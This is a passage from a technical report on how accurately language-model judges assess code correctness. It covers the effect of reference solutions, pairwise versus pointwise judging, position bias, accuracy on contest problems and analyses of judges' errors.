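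| Dataset | Labels | Bare question | ICE-Score | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | Tests | 0.390 → 0.570 | 0.349 → 0.475 | 0.502 → 0.612 |
| APPS | Tests | -0.058 → 0.103 | 0.140 → 0.224 | 0.153 → 0.354 |
| BigCodeBench | Tests | 0.131 → 0.251 | 0.117 → 0.321 | 0.317 → 0.392 |
| CoNaLa | Human ratings | 0.465 → 0.357 | 0.462 → 0.253 | 0.538 → 0.457 |

The reference solution helped in all nine comparisons that used test labels and hurt in all three that used human ratings. Tong and Zhang conclude that it helps more on harder tasks. CodeJudge's accuracy supports this, since the reference raised it by 7 points on HumanEval-X, 11 on APPS and 20 on BigCodeBench. But the reference raised CodeJudge's tau less on BigCodeBench than on HumanEval-X.

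The two measures disagree because much of the gain on BigCodeBench must have come from correcting a bias towards one verdict. If a yes-or-no judge accepts the same share of candidates as the tests do, its accuracy depends only on that share $p$ and its correlation $r$ with the labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2p(1-p)(1-r) \;\geq\; \frac{1+r}{2}$$

When CodeJudge saw only the task description, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.317 with correctness. A judge with that correlation that accepted as many candidates as were actually correct would be right at least 66 percent of the time. CodeJudge was right only 54.6 percent of the time, so it must have accepted far too many candidates or far too few. With the reference solution, its accuracy was 74.6 percent, which is consistent with little or no bias toward accepting or rejecting.

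For a stronger judge, the size of the benefit on APPS is unclear because the paper gives two contradictory figures. CodeJudge with Llama-3-70B had a tau of 0.391 with a reference. Without one, the main table gives 0.153 and the appendix gives 0.359. The first figure would mean that even a strong model relied heavily on the reference, while the second would make the gain only 0.032, less than the standard deviation between runs. The appendix is probably right, because 0.153 is also GPT-3.5's result on the same dataset, which suggests a copying error, and because the reference added only about 0.05 to Llama-3-70B's results with the other two prompts. On BigCodeBench, the reference did help the same model substantially, raising its tau from 0.298 to 0.440.

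A reference solution may help a weak model only if the model can analyse the code first. The next table gives accuracies on HumanEval-X, averaged over Tong and Zhang's results for five programming languages.

| Judge | Bare question, NL-only | Bare question, Ref+NL | CodeJudge's two calls, NL-only | CodeJudge's two calls, Ref+NL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.7% | 55.1% | 69.3% | 72.2% |
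| CodeLlama-34B | 62.9% | 62.2% | 71.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.4% | 77.7% | 81.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2% | 76.0% | 73.1% | 80.6% |

The three Llama models gained nothing from the reference when they had to answer immediately, and the smallest lost almost five points. All three gained when they could write an analysis first. Zhuo found a slight effect of the same kind on CoNaLa. Adding a reference changed ICE-Score's per-problem tau from 0.556 to 0.554 when the model gave only a grade, and from 0.561 to 0.571 when it reasoned step by step.

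In the 2025 MCTS-Judge study, Wang, Ji and colleagues removed the reference from three methods that all used Llama-3.1-8B. CodeJudge's accuracy fell by 22.5 points on BigCodeBench, 14.7 on HumanEval-X and 6 on APPS. ICE-Score lost 11.4 and 10 points on the first two but gained 4 on APPS, where the sample of 100 problems is too small for that change to mean much. MCTS-Judge lost 6 points on BigCodeBench, 5.2 on HumanEval-X and none on APPS. Its search relies on test cases that GPT-4o writes from the description, and their expected outputs supply some of what a reference would. That can't fully explain its smaller losses, because many BigCodeBench tasks, such as drawing a chart, have no simple outputs to compare, and there the search used a different reward.

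### Why pooled and per-problem results disagree

In Zhuo's HumanEval results, adding a reference solution raised ICE-Score's pooled tau by about 0.1 but hardly changed the per-problem average. Pooled tau rose in all four languages, while per-problem tau rose in Python and JavaScript but fell in Java and C++.

One possible explanation is that the reference helps the judge decide how good a problem's candidates are overall more than it helps the judge rank them against each other. Suppose every candidate for problem A fails and every candidate for problem B passes. Without references, the judge gives all of them a 3. With references, it gives A's candidates a 1 and B's a 4. The pooled tau improves because the judge now ranks B's candidates above A's. The per-problem average does not change, because tau is undefined for a problem whose candidates all have the same label.

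This is a conjecture. Zhuo offers a different one, that some of the reference code may introduce a bias, which would explain the losses in Java and C++ but not the pooled gains. The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results. The printed criteria include the instruction to judge "based on your understanding of the reference code", and Zhuo describes changing only the evaluation steps when a reference is present. If the NL-only prompt kept that wording, the model was told to rely on code it had not been given.

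Whatever the cause, these results give a stronger reason to add a reference solution when one cut-off score is used across many problems than when the judge is picking the best candidate for a single problem.

### How a reference helps and how it misleads

A reference solution helps most when the description leaves something open. If the small task from the start of this report said only "return the second-largest value in a list", nobody could tell whether [5, 5, 3] should give 5 or 3, or what to do with [7]. The reference solution settles both, since it removes duplicates with `set` and returns None for short lists. Even a stronger judge would benefit from it, because no judge can work out a decision that the description omits. In Dong's audit study, described earlier, unclear descriptions may account for most of the failures that every model reader missed.

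A reference can also show what the task does not require. Tong and Zhang read 600 of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts and attributed 26 percent of them to misread requirements and 21 percent to demands for error handling, which the task often did not need. A reference with no check for invalid inputs suggests that the candidate needs none either. For BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on 139 libraries, a reference also shows which library function to call and with what arguments.

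Misreading the candidate's logic was the most common cause of error, at 53 percent, and a reference does less to prevent these errors. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, the judge, a 2024 model called Qwen-2.5-72B, saw the question, a reference and the full answer. It still accepted 60.56 percent of one model's invalid Python answers, most of which had a misplaced or mismatched closing bracket.

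The same reference can count against a correct candidate that works differently. This one goes through the list once and keeps track of the two largest values:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    first = second = None
    for x in nums:
        if first is None or x > first:
            first, second = x, first
        elif x != first and (second is None or x > second):
            second = x
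    return second
```

It is correct on every list of integers, including [5, 5, 3] and [7]. But it contains no `set`, no sorting and no length check, so a judge that compares the two programs line by line may report all three as missing. Tong and Zhang suspect something similar happened on CoNaLa, where the judge may have focused on differences from the reference instead of on what the code does. Models other than GPT-3.5 also did worse with the reference. Across four models with three prompts each, tau was lower with the reference in all 12 cases, though the difference was negligible in two.

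However, CoNaLa differs from the other datasets in more than one way. Its labels measure usefulness, and the human graders did not give its reference solutions full marks. Comparing candidates with a mediocre reference could lower the correlation even if the judge understood both programs perfectly.

Research on judges of ordinary text supports the idea that whether a reference helps depends on the type of task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw the source article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong items). When the judge also saw a reference text, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.618 because it began to mark correct sentences as errors. On a different set of 500 pairs, a judge given the reference answer reached 0.919, compared with 0.852 for one given background knowledge instead. The paper concludes that a reference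 helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

A reference solution usually shows the only acceptable output for each input, but it is only one of many acceptable programs. A judge should benefit from using it to work out the right outputs, but will penalise correct programs written differently if it treats the reference as a model of how the code should look. This would explain why weak models that had to answer immediately did not benefit from it. A sensible prompt would state that other algorithms are acceptable and that the description takes precedence if the two conflict, although none of these studies tested such a prompt.

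The reference may also be wrong, especially if nobody has run it. If it checked the length of `nums` instead of `distinct`, it would crash on [5, 5]. A judge that relies on it may then miss the same crash in a candidate or fault a candidate that correctly returns None.

Adding a reference solution lengthens the prompt but can make judging faster. The two calls in CodeJudge took less time with a reference for all four models. For Llama-3-70B, the average fell from 12.2 to 8.0 seconds per candidate, presumably because the model wrote a shorter analysis.

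All the prompted code judges in these comparisons date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models read code much better, so they should need less help with simple tasks. But evidence from another field suggests that strong models still depend on a reference when the prompt does not contain enough information. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 755 questions about solar-cell data. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7 percent of the correct answers because it could not verify the statistics behind them, and the smaller Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7 percent of the wrong ones.

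### When the judge writes its own reference

If there is no reference solution, the judge can solve the task itself and then compare the candidate with its own solution. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt of this kind for the general-purpose models in its pairwise judging tests. It did not test those models without this step, so its results don't show how much the step contributes.

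*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a reference-free judge does something like this anyway. It models the judge as silently solving the task and checking whether the candidate agrees. In a simple version of this model, the judge solves the task with probability $c$. When it fails, it makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate with probability $m$. For a task with one right answer, the two rates are then

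$$\text{TPR} = c \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-c)\,m$$

A judge that solves 80 percent of the tasks accepts 80 percent of the correct candidates. If a quarter of its mistakes match the candidate's, it accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones. If reading the candidate makes the judge repeat the candidate's mistake every time it fails, it accepts 20 percent of them. That figure can rise further if reading the candidate also makes the judge fail tasks it would have solved on its own.

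The model fits code only loosely. The paper limits it to tasks with a single answer and notes that it underrates judges where a simple local check is enough, as is often the case with code. For example, you don't need to write a better function to see that `sorted(nums)[-2]` crashes on a list of one item. Comparing two programs is also harder than comparing two numbers, so a judge with a correct solution of its own can still misjudge the candidate.

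Making the judge commit to its own answer first helps keep it from copying the candidate's mistake. Zhou (2026) tested this on school-level mathematics in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A judge told to recompute the answer accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2 percent. The effect may well be smaller for code, where two programs can share a bug and still look different.

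For code, it is probably safest to have the judge model write its own solution in a separate call that contains only the problem description. The same solution can be reused for every candidate for that problem. The comparison prompt should clearly label the judge's solution and the candidate, so that the judge does not grade its own solution by mistake, as sometimes happened with CodeJudge.

A reference solution written by the judge doesn't help if it is wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when a judge writes its own reference, its accuracy depends mainly on whether it can do the task. A judge that is confident in a wrong answer will penalise correct candidates for disagreeing with that answer. The paper therefore recommends the method only for models that are accurate at the kind of task being judged.

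When a model writes code, its own outline of the solution can help it much less than an expert's. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems. On average, the models solved 23.2 percent of them directly, 23.1 percent after first writing their own outline, and 37.7 percent with an expert's outline. The effect of writing their own outlines varied widely between models, with DeepSeek-R1 gaining 16.9 points and GPT-OSS-120B losing 9.6. The study did not test judges of code, but the same limit should apply to them, since a solution the judge writes from the description adds no information about the task. A stronger model could write the reference for a cheaper judge, as GPT-4o writes the tests for MCTS-Judge.

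### Explanations, comments and surrounding code

A generated answer often includes text besides the code, such as an explanation before the program or comments inside it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a judge should see this text. They gave 12 judges pairs of programs in which one passed all the tests and the other failed at least one. The judges had to pick the correct program based on the full responses, the code with its comments, or the code alone.

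| Input | Average of 12 judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 71.43% | 80.55% | 79.03% |
| Code with comments | 70.31% | 82.03% | 77.96% |
| Code alone | 69.27% | 81.39% | 79.29% |

Each layer of text adds about one point of accuracy on average. One of the three models that wrote the candidates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually wrote only code, so Jiang and colleagues used the same figures for its full responses as for its code with comments. Almost all the benefit of the surrounding text came from answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 65.4 percent. Accuracy barely changed on answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

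The two most accurate judges did not follow the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when shown full responses, and Claude 4 Sonnet did best when shown only the code, although differences of one or two points may be due to chance. An explanation may help a weaker judge by naming the algorithm, which a stronger judge can recognise from the code. Comments can also mislead a judge, so a better average score is not enough reason to keep them.

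Another option is to show the judge the rest of the project. Many CoderEval functions call other functions in the same project, and a judge that can't see them may report that they don't exist. Crupi and colleagues found that this was not a major cause of their judges' poor results. Those judges, from 2023 and early 2024, often misjudged the code for other reasons, so missing context could account for a larger share of a more accurate judge's errors.

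### When to run the reference instead

A reference solution that runs can also produce tests, as reference solutions did for the CodeScore datasets. Running a candidate on those tests avoids the errors a judge makes when reading code. Any bugs in the reference affect the tests, but they also affect a judge that relies on it.

Ref+NL judging is therefore most useful when a reference exists but running the code is impractical. The project may no longer build, the program may need special hardware, or its result may be a drawing that is hard to compare automatically. If the reference runs but the candidate doesn't, or is too risky to run, the description can include a few of the reference's inputs and outputs as examples. They settle unclear requirements without tying the judge to one algorithm.

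| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| The reference and the candidate both run | Tests made from the reference, before any judge |
| A trusted reference exists, but running the code is impractical | Ref+NL, with room for analysis before the verdict |
| A trusted reference exists, but the description is missing or only a few words long | Ref-only, plus whatever description there is |
| Nobody has checked the reference | NL-only, or Ref+NL with an instruction that the description takes precedence |
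| The aim is to predict how useful people will find the code | NL-only |
| There is no reference, and the judge usually solves such tasks | NL-only, perhaps with a solution that the judge writes before it sees the candidate |
| There is no reference, and the judge often fails at such tasks | A reference from an expert or a stronger model, then Ref+NL |

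## How accurate judges are on hard problems

A prompted judge from 2023 could be right about four times in five on short exercises such as those in HumanEval, but models of the same period did only slightly better than guessing on functions from real projects. In the CoderEval study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo was the best of eight judges, with a kappa of 0.21 in Java and 0.10 in Python.

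GPT-4-turbo appeared too lenient in Java, where it accepted 72 percent of the correct functions and 50 percent of the wrong ones. It appeared too strict in Python, where it accepted 46 percent of the correct functions and 35 percent of the wrong ones. It also rejected 47 percent of the human-written Java reference solutions, all of which pass their tests.

Most of the smaller models were worse. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82 percent of the correct Java functions and 79 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a function was correct. Code Llama 34B matched GPT-4-turbo's score of 0.21 in Java when asked only for a verdict, but never scored above 0.06 in Python.

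Later studies mostly use pairwise judging, so a common measure is useful. Suppose a judge reads one correct and one wrong program separately. You choose the one it accepts, and toss a coin if it gives both the same verdict. The chance of choosing the correct program is

$$\frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

which is also the judge's balanced accuracy. For GPT-4-turbo this is 61 percent in Java and 56 percent in Python, where a coin alone would get 50.

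### Choosing between two contest solutions

CodeJudgeBench, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, tests this choice. Its problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Seven models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, wrote several solutions to each problem. Jiang and colleagues ran the tests and, for each model and problem, randomly picked one solution that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They dropped a problem if all of a model's solutions passed or all failed, so the remaining 2,103 pairs come from problems near the limit of what each model could solve.

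A judge sees the problem and both programs and must name the correct one; it cannot declare a tie. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the programs swapped, and the benchmark averages the results. The benchmark also has pairs of repaired programs and pairs of unit tests, but the figures here are for newly written code unless stated otherwise.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Trained as a judge | Accuracy |
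|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No | 81.98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | No | 79.15% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | No | 76.89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 71.23% |
| RM-R1-32B | Yes | Yes | 65.76% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | No | Yes | 59.46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | 58.32% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | No | Yes | 57.82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | No | 53.21% |

All 17 reasoning models scored between 64 and 82 percent, and all nine others scored below 60. With this many pairs, chance can move a score by about two points, which is much less than the gap between the two groups. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging.

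### Why reasoning helps

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra text that reasoning models spend on analysing code and checking their own conclusions. One of their illustrations makes it easy to see why this matters. The task is to count how often the most frequent elements of a list occur in total. A correct solution, written slightly differently here, is:

```python
def most_frequent_total(nums):
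    tally = {x: nums.count(x) for x in set(nums)}
    top = max(tally.values())
    return sum(n for n in tally.values() if n == top)
```

The wrong program has `!=` in place of `==` in the last line. On [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3], both programs return 3, because the counts of the two less frequent numbers happen to add up to the count of the most frequent one. A judge that traced only this input would find no difference. On [4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2], the correct program returns 6 and the wrong one returns 0. A person will spot this bug at a glance, but in a 60-line contest solution the judge may have to trace several inputs before it finds one where the outputs differ. A model that must answer after a short analysis can trace only a few. A reasoning model can trace more, and it can start again if a trace contradicts its first impression.

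The reasoning models were also newer and better at programming in general, so the comparison does not isolate reasoning. Models with a shared ancestor give cleaner evidence. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and other groups then trained it further in different ways:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.15% |
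| RM-R1-14B | Judging answers against criteria it writes itself | 65.48% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Solving coding problems | 65.93% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving mathematics problems, then coding problems | 72.90% |

Training AceReason to solve problems raised its accuracy as a judge by almost nine points, but RM-R1 gained only about one point from being trained to judge. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 did slightly worse than the model it started from. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's judging data contained too little code. The prompts may also have contributed, since the general models first wrote their own solution to the problem, while the judge-trained models used the prompts their developers supplied. Training on code does not reliably make a model a better judge either, since DeepCoder gained little from it.

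### Hard pairs and hard problems

The current version of CodeJudgeBench sorts its pairs into easy, medium and hard according to how many of the top judges got them right. Scores on the hard pairs are therefore low partly because of how the pairs were sorted. If five judges chose by coin toss, and "hard" meant that at most two of them were right, they would average 31 percent on the hard pairs and 69 percent on the others, even though no pair was harder than any other.

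An earlier version from July 2025, which had 1,011 pairs from three of the seven generators, sorted them by the difficulty of the contest problem instead. The table compares Jiang and colleagues' two ways of sorting.

| Judge | Easy pairs, by judges' success | Hard pairs, by judges' success | Easy contest problems | Hard contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 62.2% | 92.4% | 77.7% |
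| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 71.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.2% | 36.6% | 71.5% | 63.6% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy of 36.6 percent reflects the choice of pairs, which were ones that similar judges had gotten wrong. The model cannot really be worse than chance at judging difficult code. The columns for contest problems better show the effect of difficulty, with these judges scoring 8 to 15 points lower on hard problems than on easy ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 72 pairs came from easy problems.

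### Scoring one program or comparing two

Jiang and colleagues also tried pointwise judging on the same kind of pairs. The judge graded each program from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and the higher grade won. Ten reasoning models gave both programs the same grade in 37 to 60 percent of pairs.

For QwQ-32B, the correct program got the higher grade in 46.1 percent of pairs, the wrong one did in 7.3 percent, and 46.6 percent were ties. Where the grades differed, then, they pointed to the correct program 86 percent of the time. If a coin settles the ties, the accuracy is

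$$0.461 + \frac{0.466}{2} = 0.694$$

The table in the current version gives QwQ-32B's pairwise accuracy as 76.9 percent on the larger set of pairs. The pointwise percentages correspond exactly to 466, 74 and 471 of 1,011 pairs, which is the size of the earlier set. On that set, Jiang and colleagues reported 75.8 percent for pairwise judging. The advantage of pairwise over pointwise judging is therefore probably about six points for this model, not the seven or eight implied by the newer figure.

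Other models gained more from comparing the two programs directly. With ties split the same way, Qwen3-32B rises from 64 to 75 percent and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 45 to 67 percent. In pointwise grading, however, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B graded the wrong program higher more often than the correct one. Poor judgment could explain this, but so could a fault in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted the grades.

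Seeing both programs helps because their differences show the judge where to look. If one program uses `<` where the other uses `<=`, the judge can check the boundary and ignore the rest. A judge that sees only one program has to examine every line equally closely. The 1-to-5 scale may also add ties, since it measures degrees of quality when the label has only two values.

Each pair in CodeJudgeBench contains exactly one correct program, but two candidates for a new task may both be wrong. A pairwise judge that must choose will still pick one of them, while a pointwise judge can reject both. Pairwise accuracy therefore measures how well a judge ranks candidates, and an 82 percent score does not mean that 82 percent of the programs the judge picks in ordinary use will work.

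### The effect of presentation order

The order of the two programs also affects pairwise judges. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping them could change a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. In the earlier set, AceReason-Nemotron-14B chose correctly in 80 percent of pairs in one order and 66 percent in the other, so swapping must have changed its choice in at least 14 percent of pairs. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 83 and 80 percent. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured whichever program came second. Qwen3-32B favoured one position for new code and the other for repaired code, so a correction for position bias based on one task may make judgments less accurate on another.

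Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of either position from the benchmark score, but it does not make single choices reliable. A practical safeguard is to ask twice, with the programs swapped, and accept the choice only if both answers pick the same program. This doubles the number of model calls and leaves a tie whenever the answers disagree. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) recommends that studies of code judges include such swaps as a control. It also reports that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave an answer in the required form for only about 44 percent of inputs, while the small Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so for about 99 percent.

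Jiang and colleagues presented an updated version of CodeJudgeBench at the ACL conference in July 2026. It adds tests with renamed variables and misleading comments, which made all the judges unstable. It still covers 26 models, and its abstract again uses Qwen3-8B, from 2025, as the example of a small model that beats much larger ones. Evidence on newer models has to come from smaller studies.

### Newer models judging single solutions

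The most informative of these studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026), uses a programming contest whose problems and submissions were not public. Fifteen people, who could use any AI tools, made 517 submissions across 13 problems, and the contest system accepted 158. Four judges read the problem statement and one program at a time and estimated the probability that the contest system had accepted the program.

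The researchers report the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. For a judge that outputs only yes or no, the ROC-AUC equals the balanced accuracy defined above. In another condition, the researchers also gave the judges some of the participant's earlier exchanges with AI tools about the problem.

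| Judge | Statement and code only | With the participant's exchanges | Time per program, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.5 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.77 | 10 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 2.7 seconds |

DeepSeek's lead over the other three is much larger than chance would explain. When it could see the exchanges, it accepted nearly 80 percent of the correct programs and fewer than 5 percent of the wrong ones at one cut-off. When Amin and colleagues chose cut-offs on one part of the data and applied them to the rest, DeepSeek's verdicts had a correlation of 0.78 with the contest results, compared with 0.21 for Claude's.

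This is not a fair ranking of the four models, because some had much more time to reason than others. DeepSeek spent more than a minute on each program, while GPT-5.2, on its default settings, answered in a second and a half. Amin and colleagues gave Gemini a reasoning budget of about 1,024 tokens and limited Claude's whole answer to the same length. A check on nine programs, too few to settle the question, suggested that the budget made little difference to Gemini's estimates. The results fit the pattern in CodeJudgeBench, where time to reason mattered more than a model's size or reputation. They do not show how GPT-5.2 or Claude would do with as much time as DeepSeek took.

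Judges in the contest also had to estimate running time as well as correctness, because 147 of the 359 rejected submissions were too slow. Most test-based benchmarks give running time little weight. The ROC-AUC pools all 13 problems, so, as with a pooled correlation, a judge can also score higher by recognising which problems are hard. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found this effect in methods that predict correctness from a model's internal signals. The predictions carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they identified difficult problems, and they were much worse at ranking several solutions to the same problem.

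Campos and colleagues also had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge their own programs with a single word, "Yes" or "No". The programs were written for either LiveCodeBench's contest problems or BigCodeBench's library-heavy tasks. None of the methods they tried for telling which verdicts to trust carried over reliably from one benchmark to the other. The two kinds of code may be hard to judge for different reasons. A contest solution contains nearly everything a judge needs to trace it, but a call to a plotting or data library doesn't show what the library does, so a judge that is wrong about the library can't correct the mistake by rereading the program. A judge that does well on contest code may therefore not do as well on code that depends on libraries.

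Judges can give wrong verdicts even on easy problems. Jin and Chen tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three sets of short programs, asking it for a verdict and an explanation. The smallest set, QuixBugs, consists of classic algorithms with one bug each.

| Dataset | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.2% | 34.1% | 82% |
| MBPP | 6.9% | 55.7% | 69% |
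| QuixBugs | 2.5% | 40.0% | 79% |

Claude almost never approved a wrong program here, but it rejected more than half of the correct MBPP solutions. Vague task descriptions may explain some of these rejections, since MBPP tasks are often a single sentence long. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude still rejected 26.2 percent of the correct HumanEval programs.

Other recent judges are too generous. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark based on developers' everyday tasks, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 450 answers that people had also scored. The judge's score differed from the human score by more than two points on 50 answers. It was too high on 31 of those, often because the code looked plausible but had a bug. The prompt asked about relevance and helpfulness, so the scores do not measure correctness alone. Still, newer models clearly do not all err in the same direction, so a cut-off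 score that suits one judge may be badly wrong for another.

Researchers use language models to judge scientific code with little evidence of how accurate these judges are. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) evaluates programs for quantum computers, and one of its task sets, QCoder, has neither tests nor reference solutions. Instead, a Claude model reads each problem and candidate program and marks the program pass or fail. Since there are no test labels, nobody can calculate the judge's true and false positive rates on these tasks. The judge also changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, so a difference between earlier and later results may come from the judge rather than the generator. A parser could do part of the judging by rejecting programs with invalid syntax, since only 58 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's QCoder programs were syntactically valid.

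### Whether judging has kept pace with generation

Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4-turbo, but the code they judge has changed too. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct program in 95 percent of the code pairs in JudgeBench, an older benchmark with programs by GPT-4o. On the earlier CodeJudgeBench set, with programs by newer models, it was right in 82 percent. The CodeJudgeBench problems were also harder, so the newer generators are not the only cause of the lower score.

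Jiang and colleagues then compared judges on the problems shared by all three generators in that set. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91 percent of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 81 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70 percent of its own. All eight judges did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs than on Claude's. A likely reason is that better generators leave subtler bugs, although Jiang and colleagues also suspect that coding style and formatting affect the judgments.

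Better generators raise the standard for judges in another way. If most candidates are correct, someone who accepts everything is already right most of the time. With $p$ for the share of correct candidates, following a judge's verdicts gives fewer errors than accepting everything only if

$$p < \frac{1 - \text{FPR}}{(1 - \text{FPR}) + (1 - \text{TPR})}$$

| Judge and task | TPR | FPR | Highest pass rate at which its verdicts reduce errors |
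|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, CoderEval in Java | 0.72 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval, with an explanation | 0.66 | 0.01 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contest programs | about 0.80 | about 0.05 | 83% |

The limit has risen, but leading generators now solve well over 90 percent of HumanEval's problems. At a pass rate of 90 percent, a judge with Claude's error rates would reject about 31 correct programs for every 10 wrong ones it caught. Using it would increase the total number of errors, though it could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong program does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

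In these studies, generators have moved ahead of judges on easy tasks. On hard problems, where generators still fail often, a judge with time to reason can separate correct from wrong programs well. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, so the gap may be narrower now. To find out, researchers would need to have those models judge code from generators of the same age, with as much time to reason as the generators had.

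## How judges go wrong and how to find out

An accuracy figure shows how often a judge is wrong but not why. To learn why, researchers read the judge's explanations for its wrong verdicts, or make controlled edits to a program and see whether the verdict changes.

### Reading the wrong verdicts

Tong and Zhang attributed 52.83 percent of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts to misreading the code, 26.42 percent to misreading the requirements and 20.75 percent to demanding needless error handling. They inspected 600 verdicts, many of them on competition problems from APPS, but the last two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of verdicts out of 600. All three match 28, 14 and 11 cases out of 53, so the breakdown may cover far fewer verdicts than the paper suggests.

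Crupi and colleagues took 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections from each of their eight judges and labelled each with one or more causes. In 37 percent of the wrong acceptances, the judge missed a bug, such as the absence of a null check that the description explicitly asked for. In 32 percent, the judge lacked the context that the function had to use particular code from elsewhere in the project. Ambiguous descriptions caused 27 percent.

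In 33 percent of the wrong rejections, the judge reported a fault that did not exist. It criticized statements that were not in the function, or claimed that the function did not meet a requirement when it did. In 19 percent, the judge misinterpreted a statement that was there. Less often, it rejected code for being inefficient, which does not make code incorrect.

Each judge contributed the same number of cases, so the weakest models, which were close to guessing, count as much as GPT-4-turbo. The labels also rely partly on the judges' own explanations. A model can reach a verdict and make up reasons afterwards, as CodeJudge sometimes did, so some labels may not match the real cause.

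Newer judges can be wrong with high confidence. In the contest study by Amin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 47 errors on 517 programs when its input also included the participants' exchanges with AI tools. It wrongly rejected 30 programs that the contest had accepted, and gave 27 of them a 20 percent or lower chance of acceptance. Rechecking only the programs with uncertain scores would have missed these 27 errors.

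The same study reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ROC-AUC of only 0.0614 on one problem, but this result probably rests on a single correct program. One problem in the contest drew 115 attempts, of which exactly one succeeded. Ranking that program above only 7 of the 114 failed attempts would give a ROC-AUC of 7/114, or 0.0614.

### Equivalent rewrites and injected bugs

A judge that follows what a program does should keep its verdict when the code changes but the behaviour does not. It should also change its verdict when a small edit breaks the program. The task of finding the second-largest value can illustrate both tests:

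```python
# Correct
def second_largest(nums):
    distinct = sorted(set(nums))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) > 1 else None

# Equivalent rewrite
def second_largest(values):
    found = sorted(set(values))
    if len(found) < 2:
        return None
    return found[-2]

# One injected bug
def second_largest(nums):
    distinct = sorted(set(nums))
    return distinct[-2] if len(distinct) != 1 else None
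```

The third version crashes on an empty list but is correct on every other input. It passes all four tests from the start of this reference, so anyone who injects bugs also needs tests that can expose them.

Crupi and colleagues ran both tests on 332 correct functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted. They used a mutation tool to introduce a bug into each function with one small random edit. They also wrote an equivalent version of each original function by hand, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent statements, renaming a variable or adding an unused line.

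GPT-4-turbo still accepted 79 percent of the rewritten Java functions and 64 percent of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 54 percent in Java and 46 percent in Python. Both models rejected at least 88 percent of the functions with injected bugs, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97 percent of the Python ones.

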